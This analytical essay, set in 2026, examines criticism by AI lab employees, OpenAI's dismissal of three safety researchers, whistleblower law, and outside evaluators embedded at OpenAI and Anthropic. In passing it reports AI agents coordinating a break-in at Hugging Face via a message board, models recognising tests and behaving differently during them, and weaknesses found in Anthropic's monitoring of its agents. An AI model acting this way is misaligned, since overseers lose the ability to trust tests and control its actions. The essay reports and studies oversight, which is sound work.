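In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The letter was probably the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

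Employees take less risk by signing a joint letter than by criticising their lab alone. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares at stake and expects a 5% chance of dismissal for speaking out alone. The expected loss is $100,000. If the lab would dismiss at most five of 1,300 signatories, chosen at random, the risk falls to about 0.4% and the expected loss to less than $8,000. These figures are invented, but they suggest why far more people would sign a letter than write one themselves. But 1,300 people can agree only on something fairly general. Their signatures are good evidence that worry about the pace of development was widespread inside the labs, and almost no evidence about the safety of any particular model.

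Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 7 September, after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". In his view, OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any competitor to behave as well.

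Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic then publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

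Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them.

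Hubinger's 10% estimate gives outsiders little new information. As Nolan points out, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster from humans losing control of advanced AI. Outsiders learn more from Hubinger's statement about the missing plan, because he leads some of the people who would have to write it. The statement also reflects badly on his own department, and publishing it was awkward when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A sceptic could still say that it helps him ask for a bigger budget.

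The two men agreed with Coxon that people at the labs feared extinction, that alignment was unsolved and that companies were racing. In the posts that Nolan quotes, neither repeats Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, but a reader could easily take "Jacob is correct" as support for the whole resignation letter. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also reports Hubinger's agreement and his remark about the plan.

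Neither man seems to have suffered for speaking. In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* still described Hubinger as Anthropic's head of alignment science. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had meanwhile published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Hubinger and Marks were criticising a race that Amodei also said he disliked, so other employees can't infer from their case what would happen if they accused Anthropic of misreporting a test.

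Their posts also had an effect outside the company. In Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), a House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

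The disagreement between staff and management continued into the autumn. The New Voice of Ukraine summarises an Axios report based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some researchers thought humans could keep control of much stronger systems, while others wanted to pause the training of new models. The people Axios interviewed also worried that models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had said so publicly in September. This kind of insider criticism is useful because outsiders can learn from it why a good test result may mean less than it seems to, and other researchers can check it by experiment.

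### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

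A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the company's working norms and that their dismissal had frightened their former colleagues. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News.

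OpenAI has not published the details. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak says OpenAI told him the opposite in person, but not in writing. The table lists what is disputed about each researcher and which records could help settle it.

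| Researcher | Conduct in dispute | The researcher's account | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing | His messages to METR and dated copies of the policies |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Requests to the IT department and access logs |
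| Balesni | Sharing material with outsiders while working on an agreement between companies | Board members and top executives knew of the work; he removed sensitive details and consulted his managers | The files he shared and his managers' replies |

The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, but the researchers wrote that the company was still developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself. Both could be right if a clear general rule existed but nobody had explained how it applied to an unprecedented investigation. In that case, the employees might have broken the rule in good faith, and dismissal would look harsh.

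The House Democrats' letter gives another account, in which OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which also investigated the Hugging Face incident. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. They also deny being the source of an article in The Information about a model design that would be harder to monitor, and point out that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

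The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence either way. Someone leaking secrets would use them, but so would many security-minded people with nothing to hide. The deleted messages could also have cleared the researchers. A technical contact for an outside investigator presumably has to share some information that isn't public, so the three probably mean by their denial that they shared nothing OpenAI had not authorised. The dispute therefore still depends on what the policies allowed.

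OpenAI had reason to be strict. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. After recent intrusions, a lab might well decide that informal contact with outsiders had become too risky. But a company that wanted to get rid of inconvenient safety researchers could also cite security, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

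In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. OpenAI disputed parts of his account. Two such episodes look suspicious, but safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so they have more chances to break rules about information. The pattern would be much more informative if OpenAI said how many other employees it had dismissed for similar breaches.

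The public evidence therefore doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. The effect on their colleagues is easier to predict, because it depends on what those colleagues think happened. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. She has an interest in saying so, but even an employee who trusts OpenAI may now avoid a useful conversation with an outside expert if nobody can say which conversations are allowed. As a result, outsiders can infer less from the silence of OpenAI's safety staff than they could in September.

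The letter's most practical request was for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would place little burden on OpenAI and protect both its secrets and its staff. The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promises to admit outside assessors and to avoid model designs that would make reasoning harder to monitor. The agreement with Transluce in November shows that the dismissals did not end outside assessment at OpenAI altogether.

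### Staying compared with leaving

Most well-known criticism of AI labs has come from people who were leaving. In February 2026, for example, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly quit within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, Anthropic senior safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". The next table compares several people who left with the two Anthropic researchers who stayed.

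| Critic | Position when speaking | What the critic said about the employer | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | Leaving Google | It had acted responsibly | Became one of the best-known voices on AI risk |
| Jan Leike, 2024 | Just resigned from OpenAI | Safety had taken a back seat to new products | Joined Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | Had left OpenAI | He had lost confidence that it would act responsibly | Expected to lose millions of dollars in shares, until OpenAI changed its policy |
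| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Leaving Anthropic | It was locked in an irresponsible race | Invited to testify to New York City Council |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, 2026 | Employed at Anthropic | Hubinger said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence; Marks spoke of AI developers in general | No reported punishment |
| David Robinson, 2026 | Had left OpenAI | It was moving too fast to take enough care | OpenAI listed the safeguards it was improving |

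Leaving a lab doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong there. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said he left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. Leike, by contrast, had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent systems and said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, a complaint specific enough to check against OpenAI's records. He soon went to a competitor, as Meyer (2024) mentions in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. The move gave him a motive for criticising OpenAI, but it is also what one would expect of a researcher who thought another lab took safety more seriously.

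Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and that this approach no longer worked. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which have several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

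People who leave no longer need permission to speak to journalists, but confidentiality agreements still bind them and their knowledge starts to go out of date. A lab may release several models in a year, so someone who left six months ago may never have seen the model people are arguing about.

An employee who stays can describe what the lab is doing now, answer follow-up questions and try to change the next decision. Colleagues can contradict the employee if the description is wrong, and the employer's reaction gives outsiders a little evidence of whether it keeps its promises about openness. The main weakness is that readers don't know what the employee has decided to leave out. Hubinger could publicly admit the lack of a plan, but neither he nor anyone else at Anthropic could freely publish the internal documents that would show how far the work had got.

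Critics who stay and critics who leave can also reinforce each other, as in Hirschman's example of East Germany. Hubinger and Marks spoke up in reply to Coxon's resignation, and their confirmation made it harder to dismiss him as one disaffected employee. Coxon kept using his freedom to speak after he left. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker invited him to a hearing on AI bills alongside representatives of the largest AI companies.

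### Whether safety staff should take public positions

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to the "Right to Warn" letter on the day it appeared. He argued that safety work depends on everyone in the company trusting the safety team to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". Engineers who expect their mistakes to reach the press may stop telling safety researchers about them. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive keeps information from an independent board for a similar reason.

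Other safety researchers prefer to work quietly because they expect to achieve more that way. On this view, an internal memo reaches the people who decide how a lab trains its models, while most people who hear a public attack have no say in the matter. One person's interview may also lead senior managers to see safety staff in general as troublemakers, making it harder for that person's colleagues to get safeguards adopted. Big companies commonly require employees to get permission for interviews and sometimes want to edit podcasts, and an employee who embarrasses the company may not get permission again.

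Advocates of speaking out argue that safety researchers can mislead the public by staying silent about their concerns. Labs often cite their alignment research as a reason to let them continue. If the researchers appear in public only to describe promising results, listeners may conclude that the experts have the problem under control. On this view, an employee who does this while privately thinking the race should stop is helping to mislead people, even if everything they say is true. Advocates also argue that most people judge what is safe to say by what their colleagues say, so a few respected researchers who speak plainly and keep their jobs can make it easier for everyone else to do the same.

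Achiam's objection is much stronger against revealing confidential facts than against stating an opinion. When Marks wrote that alignment methods were unreliable, he revealed nothing a colleague had told him in confidence. Both kinds of statement can annoy managers, but that depends on the managers. At Anthropic, the chief executive took the same side in his essay as the staff who had spoken out. By OpenAI's account, the three researchers there got into trouble over how they handled information. They had mostly been using the quiet channels that cautious colleagues recommend, and Balesni said that directors and top executives knew what he was doing. Quiet influence is evidently risky too, and when it fails, the public may never learn that anyone tried.

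It would be reasonable to expect more public criticism from prominent employees than from junior ones. A junior engineer with no public profile probably achieves little by posting on social media and may do more good by speaking up in a meeting. The head of a lab's alignment team already shapes public opinion by appearing in the lab's announcements, so their silence about an unsolved problem is more misleading.

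### What the law protects

When the "Right to Warn" letter came out, American law protected whistleblowers mainly when they reported illegal activity. Kokotajlo told TIME that this was little use in an industry with hardly any rules. California has since partly filled this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act includes protection for employees whose work is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents.

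Under SB 53, a lab may not punish these employees for disclosing certain information, or use a contract to stop them. The protection covers disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above the employee or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk can break the law, so an employee can report a dishonest safety claim. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

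The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and keep them informed about what happens to the report. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the lab, which holds the records, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Outsiders could not tell whether this was true in Mitchell's case.

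The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers a wider range of people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. It applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields, and from August 2026 the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. People normally report inside the organisation or to an authority. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authority fails to act in time or the breach may present an imminent danger to the public. But it protects people who report breaches, and it may be of little use to a researcher in California who has no working connection with Europe.

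US senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees nationwide who tell their employer, a federal authority or Congress about a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, and it would void contracts that take these rights away. It does not appear to have become law. Federal rules already protect staff who report fraud on investors, and these became more relevant to Anthropic when it sold shares to the public. An Anthropic researcher who believes the company has misled shareholders about a serious safety problem can now report it under these rules, which wouldn't apply if the company had misled only the public.

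### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

Each of these laws depends on what the employee reports and to whom. The table simplifies them by leaving out most of their conditions.

| What the employee does | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells an authority that the lab broke an AI safety law | Protected | Protected | Protected if the law is federal |
| Tells an authority about lawful conduct that could cause a catastrophe | Protected if the danger is specific and substantial | Mostly not | Protected if the danger is specific and substantial |
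| Tells an authority about a lawful but serious danger below the catastrophe threshold | Not protected | Mostly not | Protected if the danger is specific and substantial |
| Gives an outside evaluator confidential facts without permission | Not protected | Mostly not | Not protected |
| Publicly says that the lab has no adequate safety plan | Not protected | Not protected unless it reveals a breach | Not protected |

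If OpenAI had punished the employees who warned its executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, SB 53 might not have protected them. They spoke to people with authority over them, which is one of the routes the law allows. But they would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the tests posed a specific danger of a catastrophe, and at that point they knew only that agents were running without enough supervision. The break-in that followed was serious but caused no known deaths. A court might have decided that the danger they described was too small or too vague.

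Gradual changes fit the law even less well. Korbak and his colleagues worried that models' written reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. Perhaps no single design decision creates a specific and substantial danger, and no law mentioned here forbids a lab from building a model whose reasoning people can't follow. A researcher could be right that a series of such decisions will end in disaster and still find no point at which the law clearly protects a disclosure.

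It would be equally hard to argue that SB 53 covers Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan, since he made it publicly. Employers in most of the United States can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't prohibit, so a senior researcher who writes such a post is mostly relying on the employer's goodwill or its fear of bad publicity. California gives employees some protection for political activity outside work, but it is uncertain how far this would cover criticism of their employer's products.

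There are good reasons not to protect every disclosure. Details of a model's design could help a competitor or a hostile government, and an employee may be wrong about the danger. A law that allowed staff to give any worrying document to any outsider would make labs hide documents from their own safety teams. But these reasons don't justify denying protection to employees who report a lawful but dangerous practice to a regulator that can keep secrets, even if the expected harm is well below 50 deaths.

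The House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. These included what the three researchers had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. A promise could cover lawful conduct that the statutes don't protect. But an employee would have trouble enforcing it unless OpenAI wrote it into employment contracts and defined which outsiders its staff may talk to.

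## Outside assessors given access inside the labs

Employees who give confidential evidence to an outside evaluator have little legal protection, so evaluators usually see such evidence only when a lab gives them access. Meta made a similar arrangement with academics around the 2020 US presidential election, letting them study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. The academics took no pay from the company, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the text of their papers. Meta paid for the research, and its employees handled the raw data, partly to protect users' privacy.

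Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. Writing in *Science* in 2023, he called the studies rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. Meta's staff knew what data the company had and how its systems worked. The academics often didn't know what to ask for, and Meta had little reason to tell them everything.

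In 2024 other researchers, also writing in *Science*, pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its news feed around the election to show less misinformation. One of the main experiments was running at the time, so its results may not describe Facebook's usual algorithm. The academics' control over the text could not prevent this problem, because it came from the product they were studying.

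### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR worked under tighter limits when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Two of its staff and a contractor for Redwood Research did the work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

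The investigators concentrated on what OpenAI's agents did and how they reasoned. They had far less information about why OpenAI's managers missed the warning signs, so the public still depends largely on OpenAI's own account of that. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the agents coordinated the break-in through a message board, since people from two other organisations examined the evidence, but less confident that they have heard everything about the company's mistakes.

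An assessor with limited access can still produce good evidence if they find a fault. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Anthropic could confirm each weakness by reproducing it, so METR's independence hardly mattered. Independence would have been much more important if the employee had found nothing, because readers would then have needed to know how hard the employee had tried and what Anthropic hadn't let them access.

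### Agreeing with Anthropic but not with its evidence

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and keeps a fuller version for internal use. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of part of the August 2026 report. The reviewers read the internal version but had no other inside evidence. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

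METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of their alignment training or the company's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A reviewer can reject much of the evidence for a conclusion and still have good reason to agree with it. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be both misaligned and capable of causing one. The reviewer has good evidence that the model has only a 1% chance of being capable enough, but the evidence about alignment is so poor that the chance of misalignment could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. If the two are independent, the risk is between 0.05% and 0.5%, which is fairly low either way. Now suppose a later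 model has a 40% chance of being capable enough. With the same evidence about alignment, the risk could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show why METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 is weak evidence about the risk from their successors.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold them, but anyone who read only the public version would have been too reassured. METR could correct this without revealing the examples, because assessors who can't publish evidence can still tell readers whether it strengthens or weakens the company's claims.

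Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such a critical review to be published when it could have stopped it. But a veto weakens every review written under it, because even if reviewers state that the company removed nothing, readers can't tell whether it blocked another review. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, but it would be better if readers could rule it out.

For a second review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data as well as the internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell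 readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development alarmed people in the field and led to calls for regulation. An ordinary outsider could not have measured the speedup, and an employee would have needed the company's permission to publish the results.

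### OpenAI's four embedded assessments

OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that it would admit assessors from four organisations. Besides METR and Transluce, it chose Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the OpenAI statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

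| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably a separate test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
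| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December; public results on released models only |

The programme gives these organisations much more than the usual chance to test a finished model. Apollo, for example, gets unreleased models, versions saved during training, records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, and conversations with researchers. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

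There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it gives OpenAI control over the evidence that would be hardest to find in a database, such as a manager telling staff to ignore a warning. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps, though readers won't know whether OpenAI refused because the information was false or because it was embarrassing.

OpenAI also decides which employees the assessors may freely talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That largely defeats the purpose of going to an outsider for an employee who wants to complain about management. Some employees may welcome an approved list, because OpenAI had dismissed METR's technical contact the month before and staff could reasonably wonder what they were allowed to say. But employees who aren't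 on the list have even more reason to keep quiet.

An approved list can also miss a problem by accident. Suppose 200 employees work on matters relevant to an assessment and OpenAI approves 20 of them at random. If ten of the 200 know about a particular fault, the list has a 66% chance of including at least one of them. If only three know, the chance falls to 27%. The leaders who failed to understand the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in might have recommended, in good faith, colleagues who knew no more than they did.

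OpenAI can request redactions from both Transluce and Apollo, but Apollo's terms rule out requests made simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish what further access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. Zico Kolter's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, including anything cut from the public report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This will give the committee evidence that doesn't come from management, which OpenAI's directors have badly lacked, but the public still won't know how the committee responds.

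OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. In September OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before assessors made them public, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit, but makes less sense for a finding that OpenAI's tests are too weak to justify a release, because the model may already be on sale when the finding is published.

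Conflicts of interest matter particularly for Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire's owners value staying separate. But Goodfire also has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI, which might still want to buy it or hire it again. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. That is fine for helping OpenAI's researchers understand their models, but Goodfire's findings will be weaker evidence for the public than METR's or Transluce's.

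### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the November programme gives them less. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might have learned what worried staff.

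OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, wrote that they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even if all of this is true, the programme may not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI instead presented it as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may well meet the accord, but suspects OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger commitment.

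In September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted considerably less from OpenAI. It acknowledged this in the title of its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Accepting was probably the right decision, since six people working inside OpenAI for four months will learn much more than six people outside. But an assessor that depends on a lab for access, and hopes for a longer second visit, has a reason to soften its criticism of that lab.

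Charnock and colleagues propose a clearer standard. Assessors would see whatever the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, and the lab would grant any further request unless it gave them a specific reason for refusing. This would shift some of the burden that Wagner noticed at Facebook. Assessors would still have to think of the right questions, but they could look through what the lab's own staff can see before asking them.

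### Anthropic's programme and its critics

Anthropic made its promise before OpenAI did. In a September essay, Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators permanently and compared them with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. METR's critical review of the risk report came out five days after the announcement, but under the older terms, which included the veto.

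As described, this goes further than OpenAI's programme, because the access is ongoing and not limited to a single training run or set of tests. It is too early to say how well it works. The company's staff and AI agents produce far more material than six people can read, and "employee-like" access could be broad or narrow, since most employees can't see everything either.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to withdraw, and that METR has too few staff for the job. Gyges also objects to the comparison with bank regulation, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank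 can't remove its regulator.

The October review called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is good evidence against the suspicion that friendship makes METR soft on the company. But friends can still share assumptions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research warning of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and lab employees have similar ideas about which AI risks matter. Such evaluators might be severe about the dangers that they and the labs both worry about, but never look for others.

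The review does not answer Gyges's point about power. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access after a damaging report, METR could say so publicly and the company would look bad, but METR would have no way to regain access. Even if Anthropic never makes this threat, reviewers who know that access depends on goodwill may soften a sentence without noticing, much as the auditors and agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments did.

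Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it gains if they believe AI is safe. It is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a partnership worth billions is in tension with Anthropic's statement that evaluators should be independent of the company they evaluate. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system yet exists for funding independent evaluation.

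### Who should pay and who should choose

Several groups have proposed rules for such work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to check labs' safety and security claims. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to report the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues take their equity rule from a 2025 paper on operating conditions by Conrad Stosz and others, which appears to be AEF-1 itself. The table compares the main proposals with what the labs do now.

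| Issue | Proposed rule | Practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Brundage and colleagues: disclose all financial ties and urgently explore ways for auditors to depend less on the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues: companies pay into a common fund | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI; Anthropic and Accenture each invest in evaluation |
| Choice of assessor | Kalkar and colleagues: the fund's administrator chooses | The lab chooses |
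| Publication | Charnock and colleagues: detailed reports at least quarterly, with the assessor in editorial control | Varies by contract; labs can usually redact confidential material |
| Equity | Stosz and colleagues: nobody assesses a company if they or a close relative directly hold its shares | Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess |
| Staff moves | Brundage and colleagues: cooling-off periods in both directions | OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods |

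Letting a lab choose its assessor may matter more than letting it pay the assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI labs will do the same. Shopping around distorts the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A lab that could privately ask three evaluators and publish only the best verdict would get a pass for an unsafe model about 66% of the time.

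Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require companies to pay fees into a fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help to govern the fund. American law already uses a similar method to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. The fund would prevent any single lab from rewarding a lenient evaluator with more work, though the administrator could still have favourites. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid evaluators to sell advice to companies they assess, since an evaluator could lose a lucrative consulting contract after a bad report.

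Brundage and colleagues would let companies keep hiring their own auditors, but with standard contract terms to discourage shopping for a lenient one and an official body to supervise the auditors. This would be quicker to set up than a compulsory fund, which needs legislation. But it leaves more of the problem unsolved, because a lab that can't negotiate the terms can still choose the auditor with the gentlest reputation.

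New laws have begun to reduce the labs' discretion. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit by a competent and financially independent third party. Under the law, developers must "retain" the auditor, so they apparently still choose who it is. A California law passed in September 2026 lets evaluators apply for official recognition as independent, but doesn't require any lab to use them.

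### What the public should see

The proposals differ on what the public should see. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports that give findings, supporting evidence and any recommendations the lab hasn't yet acted on. The lab could redact sensitive information, but the assessor would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. The lab would then have to publish a plan for responding. Kalkar and colleagues want the full report to go to the company and an oversight body, and the public to get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations.

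For now, detailed reports are a better choice than short statements. With a short statement, the public would have to trust both the evaluator and the oversight body that received the full report, and no such body yet has much of a record with AI labs. METR's October review was informative mainly because readers could see why METR agreed with Anthropic, and an overall verdict of "low risk" would have hidden the most worrying part. Still, a short statement would protect secrets better, and an oversight body with real power could act on the full report without waiting for press coverage.

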